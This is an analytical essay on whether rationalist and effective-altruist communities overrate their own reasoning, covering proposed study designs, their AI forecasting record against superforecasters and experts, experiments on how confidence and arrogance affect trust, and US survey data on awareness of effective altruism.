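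To measure overplacement, the researchers would give everyone a reasoning test and then ask what share of the public they thought they had beaten. Suppose a rationalist beats 97% of the public and guesses 99%, while a programmer from the comparison group beats 90% and guesses 95%. The rationalist overplaces himself by two points and the programmer by five, but the rationalist could not have overplaced himself by more than three, because nobody can beat more than 100% of people. The researchers should therefore also ask everyone to guess their rank within their own group, where people who beat most of the public have more room to overestimate themselves.

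Measuring belief superiority would require different questions. Participants would give their views on several subjects, some related to AI and some not, state how certain they were, and then rate how much more correct their views were than other people's. Members who felt superior only about AI might have studied it more, but critics would have a much better case if members felt just as superior about nutrition or monetary policy.

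Since members know which answers to a humility questionnaire look humble, the researchers should also ask participants' colleagues to rate them. They could also show participants an expert's answer that contradicts their own and record how much participants change theirs. Some of the expert answers should be wrong, because a person who always defers to the expert is suggestible rather than humble.

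The researchers could ask each participant to estimate how well the average member of their community, the average professor and the average member of the public did on the test. The aim would be to detect members who are confident in the group but not in themselves.

Such a study would not need to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each. For a fairly small difference of 0.3 standard deviations, that is about 180 people per group, fewer than took LessWrong's survey in 2024. Finding a good comparison group and persuading reluctant people to answer would be harder than finding enough rationalists.

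The researchers should also test new members when they join and again after a year or two. If newcomers already overplace themselves as much as veterans do, the community probably attracts such people. If their estimates of themselves rise while their scores stay the same, they are probably learning to overplace themselves there.

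## Whether their confidence is borne out by their record

People who think they reason better than others may be right, and one way to test this is to compare both groups' predictions with what happened. Rationalists and effective altruists have made many dated predictions about AI, and some of their successes are striking. A fair assessment must also count their failures and judge the experts and sceptics they disagreed with by the same standard.

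### The medal that superforecasters thought unlikely

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The 169 participants were either experts on these subjects or superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, the first whose answers became known.

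One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had thought this very unlikely to happen so soon, and had also underestimated how well language models would do on three standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

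| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The scoring rule from the example of the two engineers is called the Brier score, and its worst possible value is 1. For the superforecasters on the gold medal, it gives:

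(1 − 0.023)² = 0.977² ≈ 0.95

The experts scored 0.84, which is also bad. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

A single question is weak evidence, however. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 will still happen. If no AI had won gold by 2025, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, making the superforecasters look slightly more accurate. Four bad misses are stronger evidence than one, but they are not four independent tests, because the same rapid improvement in language models caused them all.

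Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical individual in either group did worse than two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend.

The experts overlapped only partly with the rationalists. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the published averages do not separate those who had from the rest. The tournament shows that specialists predicted the speed of AI progress somewhat better than skilled generalists did. This is evidence in favour of expertise, which critics accuse the AI-risk and rationalist communities of dismissing.

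The tournament cannot settle the argument about extinction either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Participants who later proved more accurate on the short-run questions were neither more nor less worried about the long run than the others. Accuracy on a short-run question, such as one about a maths contest, is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster is right about extinction.

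### What two insiders said about the same medal

Yudkowsky discussed the Olympiad in November 2021 with another alignment researcher, who recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky gave an AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold by 2025, and the other researcher gave it less than 8%.

At those figures, Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and his colleague's is 0.85, about the same as the tournament experts'. Yudkowsky's forecast was the most accurate of the four, but he too thought the medal unlikely, at about five to one against.

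According to the post, an observer who had trusted the two men equally should, in theory, now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, because he gave an AI winning the medal twice the probability his colleague did. If no AI had won, the colleague would have gained far less, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%, a ratio of 1.1. The colleague soon withdrew the doubling of trust as practical advice, writing that neither of them had thought about the question for long and that he had never worked in the field it concerned.

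One commenter on the post believed that most people working in deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would have put the probability above 16%. If so, Yudkowsky beat the superforecasters on this question by being closer to what most specialists thought.

### A story about 2026, written in 2021

The community's best-known success is the essay "What 2026 Looks Like". Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He described each year up to 2026, and meant the essay as one plausible course of events, not a list of firm predictions.

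*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024, and finds 19 right, nine ambiguous or partly right and seven wrong. (The printed totals for the last two groups are eight and six, but the yearly figures add up to nine and seven.) As one would expect, the predictions were less accurate further ahead. Seven of the nine for 2022 were right, but only seven of the 16 for 2024. One of the more impressive predictions was an estimate of how much computation the largest training run would use. Some of the worst were that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 and that the hype about AI would begin to fade.

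The grader spent about an hour grading and relied mostly on intuition. A vague claim such as "the hype is building" counted as much as a specific figure. The grader mentions only one other forecaster for comparison, Isaac Asimov, whose predictions looked 36 years ahead on average, so the result doesn't show whether a well-informed engineer with no interest in rationalism would have done as well in 2021.

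Kokotajlo reviewed the essay himself in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had foreseen that models would write notes to themselves before answering, and that developers would then combine several models into teams. He had expected companies to train these agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in maths, coding and web research. He had also expected AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate systems for liberals and conservatives, and he agreed he had basically got this wrong. Some of his errors were underestimates. He thought hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots by 2026, but he told Collier the real figure was already in the billions.

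Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, summed up Kokotajlo's essay in *Introducing AI 2027* as "He got it all right", then listed exceptions. That was an exaggeration, but the record is still very good. However, people chose Kokotajlo as an example after he had succeeded. If fifty enthusiasts had each written such an essay, the best of the fifty would look prescient even if luck explained much of the difference. Kokotajlo told Collier that several people at OpenAI and Anthropic, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected human-level AI by now. He added that far more people had dismissed the idea as science fiction.

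Collier, who describes herself as a sensible moderate by instinct, agreed that the "crazy bullish futurists" had the better record so far. Dan Williams (2026) also agrees, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, which is more telling because he is a sceptic. He doubts that AI will soon improve itself so quickly that it leaves humans far behind and remakes the world within a few years, but he thinks the forecasting record on AI's capabilities seems to favour the people who believe this over many of their critics. Pinker, for example, doubted that larger models would stop making GPT-3's mistakes.

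As evidence, Williams compares the superforecasters' 2.3% with Kokotajlo's essay. This is a little unfair, because it matches one of the superforecasters' worst answers with one rationalist's best work. His distinction between direction and speed is more useful. He argues that the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that believers are wrong about how fast and how far AI will go, not about its direction. But direction is easier to predict than speed and scale, which are what the believers' more unusual claims are about. Many people who never read LessWrong expected AI to improve a great deal, and they would have been right about the direction too.

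### The moving dates of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland have changed their minds most often about how fast AI will advance. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task.

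| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat from a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. The authors objected that they had never been confident about 2027, and that reporters had confused the most likely year with the median, the date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. The two can be years apart. Someone who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and the rest to later years has 2027 as the most likely year but 2030 as the median. The authors admit that they had not displayed their medians very prominently, and the title of their report, AI 2027, included the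 year.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier, because AI had improved at programming faster than the authors expected. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its authors now thought 2027 would probably bring an AI researcher so capable that a company would rather have it than the best human team without AI, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

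The main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, under Kokotajlo's version of their own model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. If the estimate is right, the model's Brier score on that question is above 0.92, nearly as bad as the superforecasters' on the gold medal. METR's estimate is rough, though, and METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to three times the old one.

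A good forecaster should change a forecast when new evidence comes in, and these authors publish every change. They also grade their own predictions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. For example, they had predicted that the best model would score 85% on a test of repairing real software by the middle of 2025, but it scored 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

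This is far more accountability than most commentators on AI accept. But the median date moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 and most of the way back in about a year and a half, so the forecasts are too unsteady for readers to rely on any particular date. They still give readers good reason to prepare for an early one.

### Predictions that failed, and a man they trusted

Yudkowsky's record is worse than Kokotajlo's. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel recalls that Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would soon wipe out humanity, and that his own small team could build AGI before 2010. He was also confident that AI would advance in a sudden leap within a single project, without needing much computing power. People can still dispute whether a leap is coming, but he was badly wrong about computing power, on which the leading AI companies are now spending hundreds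 of billions of dollars.

Less famous members have made more ordinary forecasting mistakes. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of forecasts that came due that year, marks one contributor's belief that a small model that never stopped learning would match GPT-4 within six months as false. Lifland wrote in 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, the same mistake the superforecasters made.

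Bullish forecasters are not always more accurate, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive forecasts about benchmarks. The respondents as a group predicted a score of 88% on the software-repair test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%, so the most bullish were probably further off. However, the same group underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half.

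The most damaging misjudgement was of Sam Bankman-Fried. Leading effective altruists encouraged him to get rich so that he could give his money away, and held him up as an example. Some of his early colleagues left his trading firm in 2018 after losing confidence in how he ran it. A jury convicted him of fraud a year after his exchange, FTX, collapsed.

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for effective altruists' trust in Sam Bankman-Fried, because trust in a donor doesn't come with a stated probability. Professional investors with much more experience of finance also believed in him, so effective altruists did no worse than they did. That would be an adequate defence if the movement claimed only ordinary judgement, but it is inadequate for a movement that claims to be unusually good at weighing evidence, especially when some of its own members had worked with him and quit.

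### If they think better, why aren't they winning?

In late 2025 a critic on the EA Forum argued more generally that if rationalists had found a reliably better way to think, it should show in fields where outsiders can check success, such as science, medicine, engineering and business. The critic saw no sign of this and concluded that rationalists had found no such method. Karnofsky had set a similar standard in 2012. The critic also asked readers to imagine learning that 3,000 people in Canada claimed to be the smartest in the world, then to consider what objective test those people would have to pass and whether LessWrong would pass it.

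A member replied that the community had been early to cryptocurrency, AI and Covid-19. The critic disputed all three and had checked the dates for Covid-19. By 2 February 2020, leading experts were telling the press that the new virus would probably become a pandemic. The worried posts on LessWrong started in mid or late February. If these dates are right, rationalists took the virus seriously before much of the public but after the epidemiologists. They did well by listening to experts early, but that is a different skill from outthinking them.

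AI is a better example, though the rationalists don't deserve all the credit. Kokotajlo credits Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and was predicting in the 2000s that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. LessWrong began only in 2009, so Legg can hardly have learned this there. The critic also recalls Yudkowsky saying in 2016 that he did not expect deep learning to lead to AGI. This is one person's memory of an exchange, but if it is accurate, Yudkowsky saw the danger early but misjudged which technology would bring it.

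A stronger reply is that success is a crude measure of reasoning. Suppose one in 100 clever programmers founds a successful company, and a course in rationality raises this to 1.5 in 100. A community of 3,000 would then produce 45 successful founders instead of 30. That would be an excellent result for a course, but an outsider could not detect it without knowing how similar people did without the course. Many members also spend their careers on problems, such as AI safety, that offer no prizes or profits for years.

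The objection therefore refutes the claim that rationalists have an art of thinking that makes ordinary people brilliant, because an effect that large would be obvious. Their habits may still help a little.

Evidence for the modest claim is weak, since the workshop graduates in LessWrong's survey reported feeling comfortable with techniques, which doesn't show that they use them well. The Center for Applied Rationality could run a better test by allocating some workshop places by lottery and asking both winners and losers a hundred forecasting questions a year later.

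Five forecasts cannot distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one, though a hundred would do much better. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the EA Forum, gives AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing each of five others. These predictions are admirably clear, but if the five likelier tasks are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see AI manage all five 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and three or fewer 26% of the time.

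### From AI to everything else

The tournament's questions about green technology show that a tendency to expect rapid change can look like skill. The experts, who had been closer on AI, expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. These experts may not have been the same people who forecast AI. But in both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and this made them more accurate only on AI, where progress was fast.

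In AI, too, the best forecasters have been more accurate about the technology than about what people would do with it. The person who graded Kokotajlo's essay had the impression that its technical claims held up better than its social ones. The same was true of *AI 2027*. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the actual pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. The scenario's largest error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI, as measured by one survey. It also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which as far as the group knew had not happened.

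Outside AI, the examples are worse. Yudkowsky lost his bet on the Higgs boson, his case against the Bank of Japan now looks weak, and some members dismissed Alzheimer's researchers whose work they had hardly read. Critics picked several of these cases because they were embarrassing, so the cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. Still, the communities have had no success outside AI comparable to their successes in it.

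Those successes most likely came from expertise. Kokotajlo had followed AI for about eight years when he wrote his essay, and he reasoned from what existing models could do to the obvious next step. People in any field learn to do this if they study it closely and check their guesses. His record is a good reason to take his next forecast about AI agents seriously, but a much weaker reason to prefer his view of Chinese politics to that of someone who has studied China for as long as he has studied AI.

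## Whether seeming superior costs a speaker trust

People who hear a warning about AI are more likely to judge the speaker by how sure he sounds, what sort of person he seems to be and whether he appears to look down on them than to look up his forecasting record. Psychologists have studied all three cues in experiments, though mostly with speakers discussing other subjects.

### Sounding certain

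In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 184 people, most of them students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. Accurate guesses improved their chances of winning $100. Each participant had a fictitious adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisers claimed to be about 95% sure of their estimates and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, an adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each one. At the end, they rated their adviser's credibility. The table gives the average ratings.

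| Adviser | When right | When wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Hesitant | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Sounding confident gained an accurate adviser 0.33 points and cost an inaccurate one 0.61. On these figures, an adviser with a chance *p* of being right should sound confident only if the likely gain outweighs the likely loss:

0.33*p* > 0.61(1 − *p*), so *p* > 0.65

This is only a rough guide, because the inaccurate advisers were wrong five times in a row, and a single mistake would probably do less damage.

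In a second experiment, with 377 people, some participants never found out whether their adviser was right. They rated accurate and inaccurate advisers about equally, but rated confident advisers about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary) higher than hesitant ones. On average, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and only 60% of the way towards a hesitant one's. Confidence also made people less likely to check. Among other participants, who could give up a lottery ticket to learn how accurate their adviser was, 35% of those with a confident adviser did so at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one.

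Confident people are not always penalized for a mistake, even when everyone learns of it. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 444 people chose a partner for a quiz with a cash prize. One group read statements from two candidates. The first claimed to have done better on a practice round than "the vast majority of people", and the second expected to have scored below average. The other group watched videos in which neither candidate mentioned the practice round, but one sprawled across the chairs and spoke confidently while the other looked down and spoke timidly. More than two-thirds of each group preferred the confident candidate.

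The researchers then revealed that both candidates had scored below average. After that, 60% of the people who had read the boast chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of those who had watched the videos still chose the confident one. The boaster went from 0.90 standard deviations ahead of his rival to 0.29 behind, while the lead of the man with the confident manner shrank from 0.75 to 0.28. A repeat with 201 people and a different quiz gave nearly the same result.

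Tenney and colleagues explain this by plausible deniability. Speakers who only sound confident can deny having claimed anything specific, which is harder after a boast that others can compare with a score. In a later experiment, a confident manner did hurt candidates when it clearly referred to their performance. The explanation also fits earlier work by co-author Cameron Anderson. In 2012 he and others found that groups tend to treat overconfident people as if they were competent, and a 2013 study found that such people kept their status even after the group had seen how badly they did.

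Nobody can check in advance whether advanced AI will kill everyone. If people respond to that warning as they do to advice about a stranger's weight, a speaker who sounds certain of catastrophe should persuade more of them than one who sounds unsure. But he will usually also make predictions that can be checked, such as when AI will reach a given benchmark. In experiments by Tenney and colleagues, witnesses who had been confidently wrong about one memory became less believable when they testified confidently about others. A forecaster who gives the wrong date for AGI could lose credibility on extinction in the same way, although the two claims are separate.

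The rationalists' habit of stating probabilities makes them more likely to lose trust when a prediction fails. Someone who writes that there is a 90% chance of AGI by 2027 has made the kind of claim that people punish when it proves wrong. A commentator who laughs at the idea on television without giving a number avoids this risk.

### Seeming arrogant

A person can be sure of a claim and still readily admit what he doesn't know. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people trust a scientist less when the scientist seems to lack that humility. In three experiments, people read an article about an invented scientist and the scientist's research. In the first experiment, one version quoted a colleague who described the scientist as "not afraid to assert what she knows", and another quoted a colleague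 who described her as "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". The table shows how much better the humble scientist did than the arrogant one, in standard deviations calculated from the published averages.

| Research topic | Participants | Trust in the scientist | Belief in the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treatment for long Covid | 317 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Talking across political divides | 369 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
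| Plant-rich diets and the climate | 371 | 0.94 | 0.31 |

In the diet experiment, 36% of people who read about the humble scientist asked for information on changing what they eat, compared with 21% of those who read about the arrogant one. The researchers found no sign that the scientist's sex or race changed the results.

The first two experiments also had a neutral version that didn't mention the scientist's humility. Readers trusted the arrogant scientist about 0.6 standard deviations less than the neutral one, but they believed the humble scientist's research no more than the neutral scientist's. A speaker can therefore lose trust by seeming arrogant, but one who already seems normal may gain little by trying to appear humble.

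Certainty helped the advisers in the weight-guessing experiment but arrogance hurt the scientist, even though her readers could not check her findings and some participants could not check their advisers. The most likely reason is that the advisers were sure only of a number, and participants knew that the advisers had seen a better picture, whereas the article described a scientist who seemed unwilling to learn from anyone. The quiz candidate who boasted of beating most people is harder to explain, because he did claim to be superior and people still wanted him at first. But they were choosing a teammate whose score would count towards their own chance of a prize, so they stood to benefit from his ability. Someone who says he sees the danger of AI more clearly than his audience offers them no such reward, and he is asking them to change their minds.

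Koetke and colleagues' articles also hurt the scientist's reputation for goodwill more than her reputation for expertise. In the long Covid experiment, the version people read accounted for 19% of the variation in how benevolent they thought she was, but only 6% of the variation in how expert they thought she was. Fiske and Dupree (2014) similarly concluded in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating* that scientists have earned the public's respect but not necessarily its trust. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Matter of Trust — and Narrative*, Fiske also found that many people suspect scientists of agendas such as getting more research money, hurting corporations or "showing superiority".

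Excellent credentials may therefore do little to reassure an AI-risk speaker's listeners, who may accept that he is clever but wonder whether he has their interests at heart. But *‘Follow the science’*, an article on trust in scientists during the pandemic, cites evidence that trust sometimes depends more on how competent people think scientists are than on other qualities.

Koetke and colleagues also asked 298 people to rate scientists in general. Those who thought scientists humbler trusted them more, with a correlation of 0.62. The link held after the researchers allowed for politics and several other differences. However, liberals rated scientists' humility about one standard deviation higher than conservatives did, which suggests that people who dislike what scientists tell them are also more likely to find them arrogant.

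Listeners may have good reason to trust a speaker less for seeming arrogant. Hall and Raimi (2018) asked people how superior they thought their views on controversial political issues were, then tested their knowledge with multiple-choice quizzes. The top of the scale meant believing that one's own view was the only correct one (Stafford, 2018). Across five studies, the people who rated their views as most superior tended to overestimate their knowledge the most.

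A large gap does not mean that these people knew less than others. Someone who expects 95% on a quiz and gets 75% has overrated himself by 20 points, but he still knows more than someone who expects 50% and gets 45%. A listener who notices belief superiority in an AI-safety researcher therefore has some reason to discount the researcher's confidence, but no reason to assume the researcher is ignorant. It is uncertain whether even a modest discount is justified, because Hall and Raimi studied political opinions, not specialists' views on their own subject.

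### Feeling judged

Effective altruists in particular may seem to claim that they are morally better as well as cleverer. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) studied how people react to a minority with moral aims by asking 47 meat-eating students for three words they associated with vegetarians. Nearly half gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The more strongly students expected vegetarians to think themselves morally superior, the more negative their words were, with a correlation of −0.52.

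The students also seem to have expected a lot of contempt from vegetarians. On a seven-point scale, they rated vegetarians 0.32 points more moral than other people, but thought vegetarians would put the gap at 2.89 points. Minson and Monin did not compare these guesses with vegetarians' actual views, so the students may have been resenting an opinion that few vegetarians hold. Similarly, an accountant whose friend leaves a good job to help prevent human extinction could take the decision as a criticism of accountancy that the friend never intended.

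Minson and Monin then tested cause and effect with 255 other meat-eaters. Half considered how vegetarians would judge their morality before rating vegetarians, and half did so afterwards. Those who considered it beforehand rated vegetarians about a third of a standard deviation lower, yet were slightly less supportive of eating meat, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Without adjusting for how people had rated vegetarians, the difference in support for eating meat could easily be chance. The order of the questions may also explain that difference, since the second group gave their views on meat just after thinking about being judged and may have felt defensive. If the result is real, people can resent a group they expect to judge them and still move towards its view.

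It is easy to read too much into these experiments. Guidetti, Graziani and Cavazza (2022) point out that 53% of the students in the first study gave only neutral or positive words. Minson and Monin themselves cite evidence that people flatter themselves more about their morality than about their competence, so a hint that someone is less intelligent may hurt less than a hint that they are less moral. In *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities* (Judge, Fernando and Tan, 2019), people thought worse of a vegan who appealed to moral duty than of one who appealed to consequences, and expected more reproach from the first. Effective altruists mostly argue from consequences, so people may resent them somewhat less.

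### From lost trust to lost belief

A speaker who loses trust does not necessarily lose the argument. An example with invented numbers shows how the two are connected. Suppose that seeming arrogant lowers an audience's trust in a speaker by 0.4 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of trust moves belief in the warning by 0.3 standard deviations. Belief then falls by:

0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 standard deviations

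If half the audience would have accepted the warning from someone who seemed less arrogant, and belief follows a bell curve, about 45% will accept it from this speaker. That loss is small for a single talk but would matter to a campaign that needs a majority.

The real figures could be quite different. In the three experiments with humble and arrogant scientists, the difference in belief was about a third of the difference in trust, which is close to the invented 0.3. But that ratio measures the effect of trust on belief only if the descriptions changed belief solely through trust. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* suggests that the effect may be much weaker. Its experiments were meant to change people's trust in scientists, and they found no effect on what people intended to do about their health. Intentions are harder to shift than beliefs, and according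 to the paper, the brief intervention probably changed only how much people trusted scientists at that moment. Still, if trust had no effect on belief, the loss in the example would be zero.

The calculation also leaves out any gain from sounding sure. If the speaker's certainty raised belief by 0.2 standard deviations, the net effect would be a gain of 0.08 standard deviations, even though he seemed arrogant. This would help to explain why some people are persuasive even though many listeners dislike them.

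Showing humility can also make people believe a speaker less. Koetke and colleagues gave 679 people an interview with a scientist who recommended taking a break from social media. In one version the scientist showed personal humility, such as a willingness to change her mind and share credit. In another she discussed the limits of her methods, and in a third the limits of her results. She seemed humbler when she showed personal humility than in a neutral interview, and people believed her research about as much. She also seemed humbler when she discussed the limits of her results, but people believed her research about half a standard deviation less. None of the three versions raised overall trust in her, perhaps because it was already above six on a seven-point scale.

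An "epistemic status" note at the top of a post, much like that scientist's discussion of her results, may convince readers that the writer is honest but also make them believe the post less. When the doubts are justified, readers ought to believe it less, so a writer should not leave out his doubts just to be believed. He can still avoid seeming arrogant in ways that don't weaken his case, such as saying who changed his mind and crediting other people for their ideas.

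### Who delivers a warning about AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people respond differently to the same warning about an AI catastrophe when it comes from a different speaker, or when the same speaker seems arrogant rather than humble. Researchers have mostly varied the message. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, in which warnings of doom did not make participants less concerned about AI's present harms. The Centre for Future Generations tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. A campaigner who fails to persuade people by talking about extinction may therefore have chosen an ineffective theme, which a humbler manner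 would not fix.

In August 2026, Engagious (2026), a firm that tests messages, tried two versions of a script on focus groups. The first groups heard references to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and regarded the dangers described as conjecture. For the next groups, the firm replaced those references with a simple account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These groups found the script much more persuasive, and many participants were horrified. The improvement could have come from dropping three famous executives, from adding a real event, or from a difference between the groups. The real event seems the most likely explanation, because people did not have to take it on trust.

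*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares whose title states its claim without hedging. Afterwards, the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event gave a median estimate of 70% for the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. The blunt title evidently did not prevent this audience from taking the danger seriously. But people who go to such a talk are probably interested already, and the survey had no comparison group that heard the same case from a more cautious speaker.

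Campaigners have started to use other messengers without waiting for better evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator received 1.6 million. An audience that much larger could easily matter more than a modest difference in trust, though view counts do not show how many viewers believed what they heard.

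The general experiments make it likely that an AI-risk speaker who seems to look down on his audience will lose some of their trust, but they are a poor guide to how much. Most participants read about an invented person once, and the claims were mild. People hear about AI repeatedly, often from speakers they already have opinions about, and they also hear critics reply. The effect may be smaller for people who find the idea of AI causing extinction ridiculous, because they have little belief to lose, and larger for people who cannot follow the technical arguments, because they have to rely more on the speaker.

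An experiment that varied how arrogant the speaker of an AI warning seemed would need to be large to detect an effect on belief. By the rule of 16/*d*² people per group, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations, about 100 per group would be enough to detect a loss of trust of 0.4, but about 1,100 would be needed to detect the resulting loss of belief of 0.12. A smaller study could easily find that arrogance reduces trust in the speaker and miss its effect on what people believe about AI.

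## What happened with the public and in politics

A reputation for arrogance can reduce support for these communities only among people who have heard of them, and in 2024 very few Americans had. In September 2026, one researcher's resignation brought the communities more attention than they had ever had, along with a campaign against them that reached the White House.

### How few people knew of effective altruism

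Between July and September 2024, the research group Rethink Priorities showed 4,890 American adults a list of terms and asked which they had heard of. By its estimate, about 12% of adults would claim to know "effective altruism", but 8% would claim to know "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. The researchers therefore asked anyone who said they understood effective altruism to explain it. According to the survey's report, *Pulse 2024*, less than 1% of adults could explain it clearly, and no more than about 2% could by a looser standard.

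Among people who passed the strict test, 51% had a positive view of effective altruism and 38% a negative one. Among everyone who met the looser standard, including those who passed the strict test, 70% had a positive view and 22% a negative one. A commenter asked whether people like effective altruism less as they learn more about it. The researchers replied that the strict test measured how sure the researchers were that someone had come across the movement, and that anyone who connected it with FTX passed automatically.

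Only 39 people passed the strict test, so the 38% who disliked the movement were about 15 people. All nine respondents who mentioned FTX were among them. Without those nine, about 20 of the remaining 30 liked the movement and six disliked it (67% against 20%), which is close to the result on the looser standard. These figures are approximate because they ignore the survey's weighting. Most of the hostility in this group therefore came from people who associated effective altruism with a fraud, which is a different complaint from arrogance.

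A second wave, which surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025, found no reliable change in awareness. Of those who knew of the movement, 65% to 70% viewed it positively and 20% to 28% negatively. People who had heard of FTX again rated the movement lower. About 20% of adults claimed to have heard of Sam Bankman-Fried, while William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom were recognized about as often as an invented name.

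Rethink Priorities also gave people who had never heard of effective altruism a short description, saying that its followers use "reasoning and evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good". Few respondents seem to have minded this kind of phrase, in which critics hear a claim to superiority. In 2024, 64% reacted positively and 9% negatively. In 2025 the figures were 57% and 7%, with the rest neutral. However, the description was friendly, and respondents did not hear from any effective altruists.

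In 2025, more than a year before the backlash of September 2026, 50% of Republicans had a positive opinion, compared with 67% of Democrats. Republicans' opinion had also fallen more than most groups' since the first wave.

These surveys included no questions about rationalists, and national averages can obscure the views of small, influential groups. Awareness was higher among people who had attended certain elite universities, and earlier work by the same researchers suggested that it might exceed 10% at such places. A poor reputation among congressional staff or newspaper editors could do harm without showing up in a survey of the general public.

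### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had joined that summer after about three years at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," he wrote. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that some of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed. Within days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, were calling for action, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that AI posed risks to national security.

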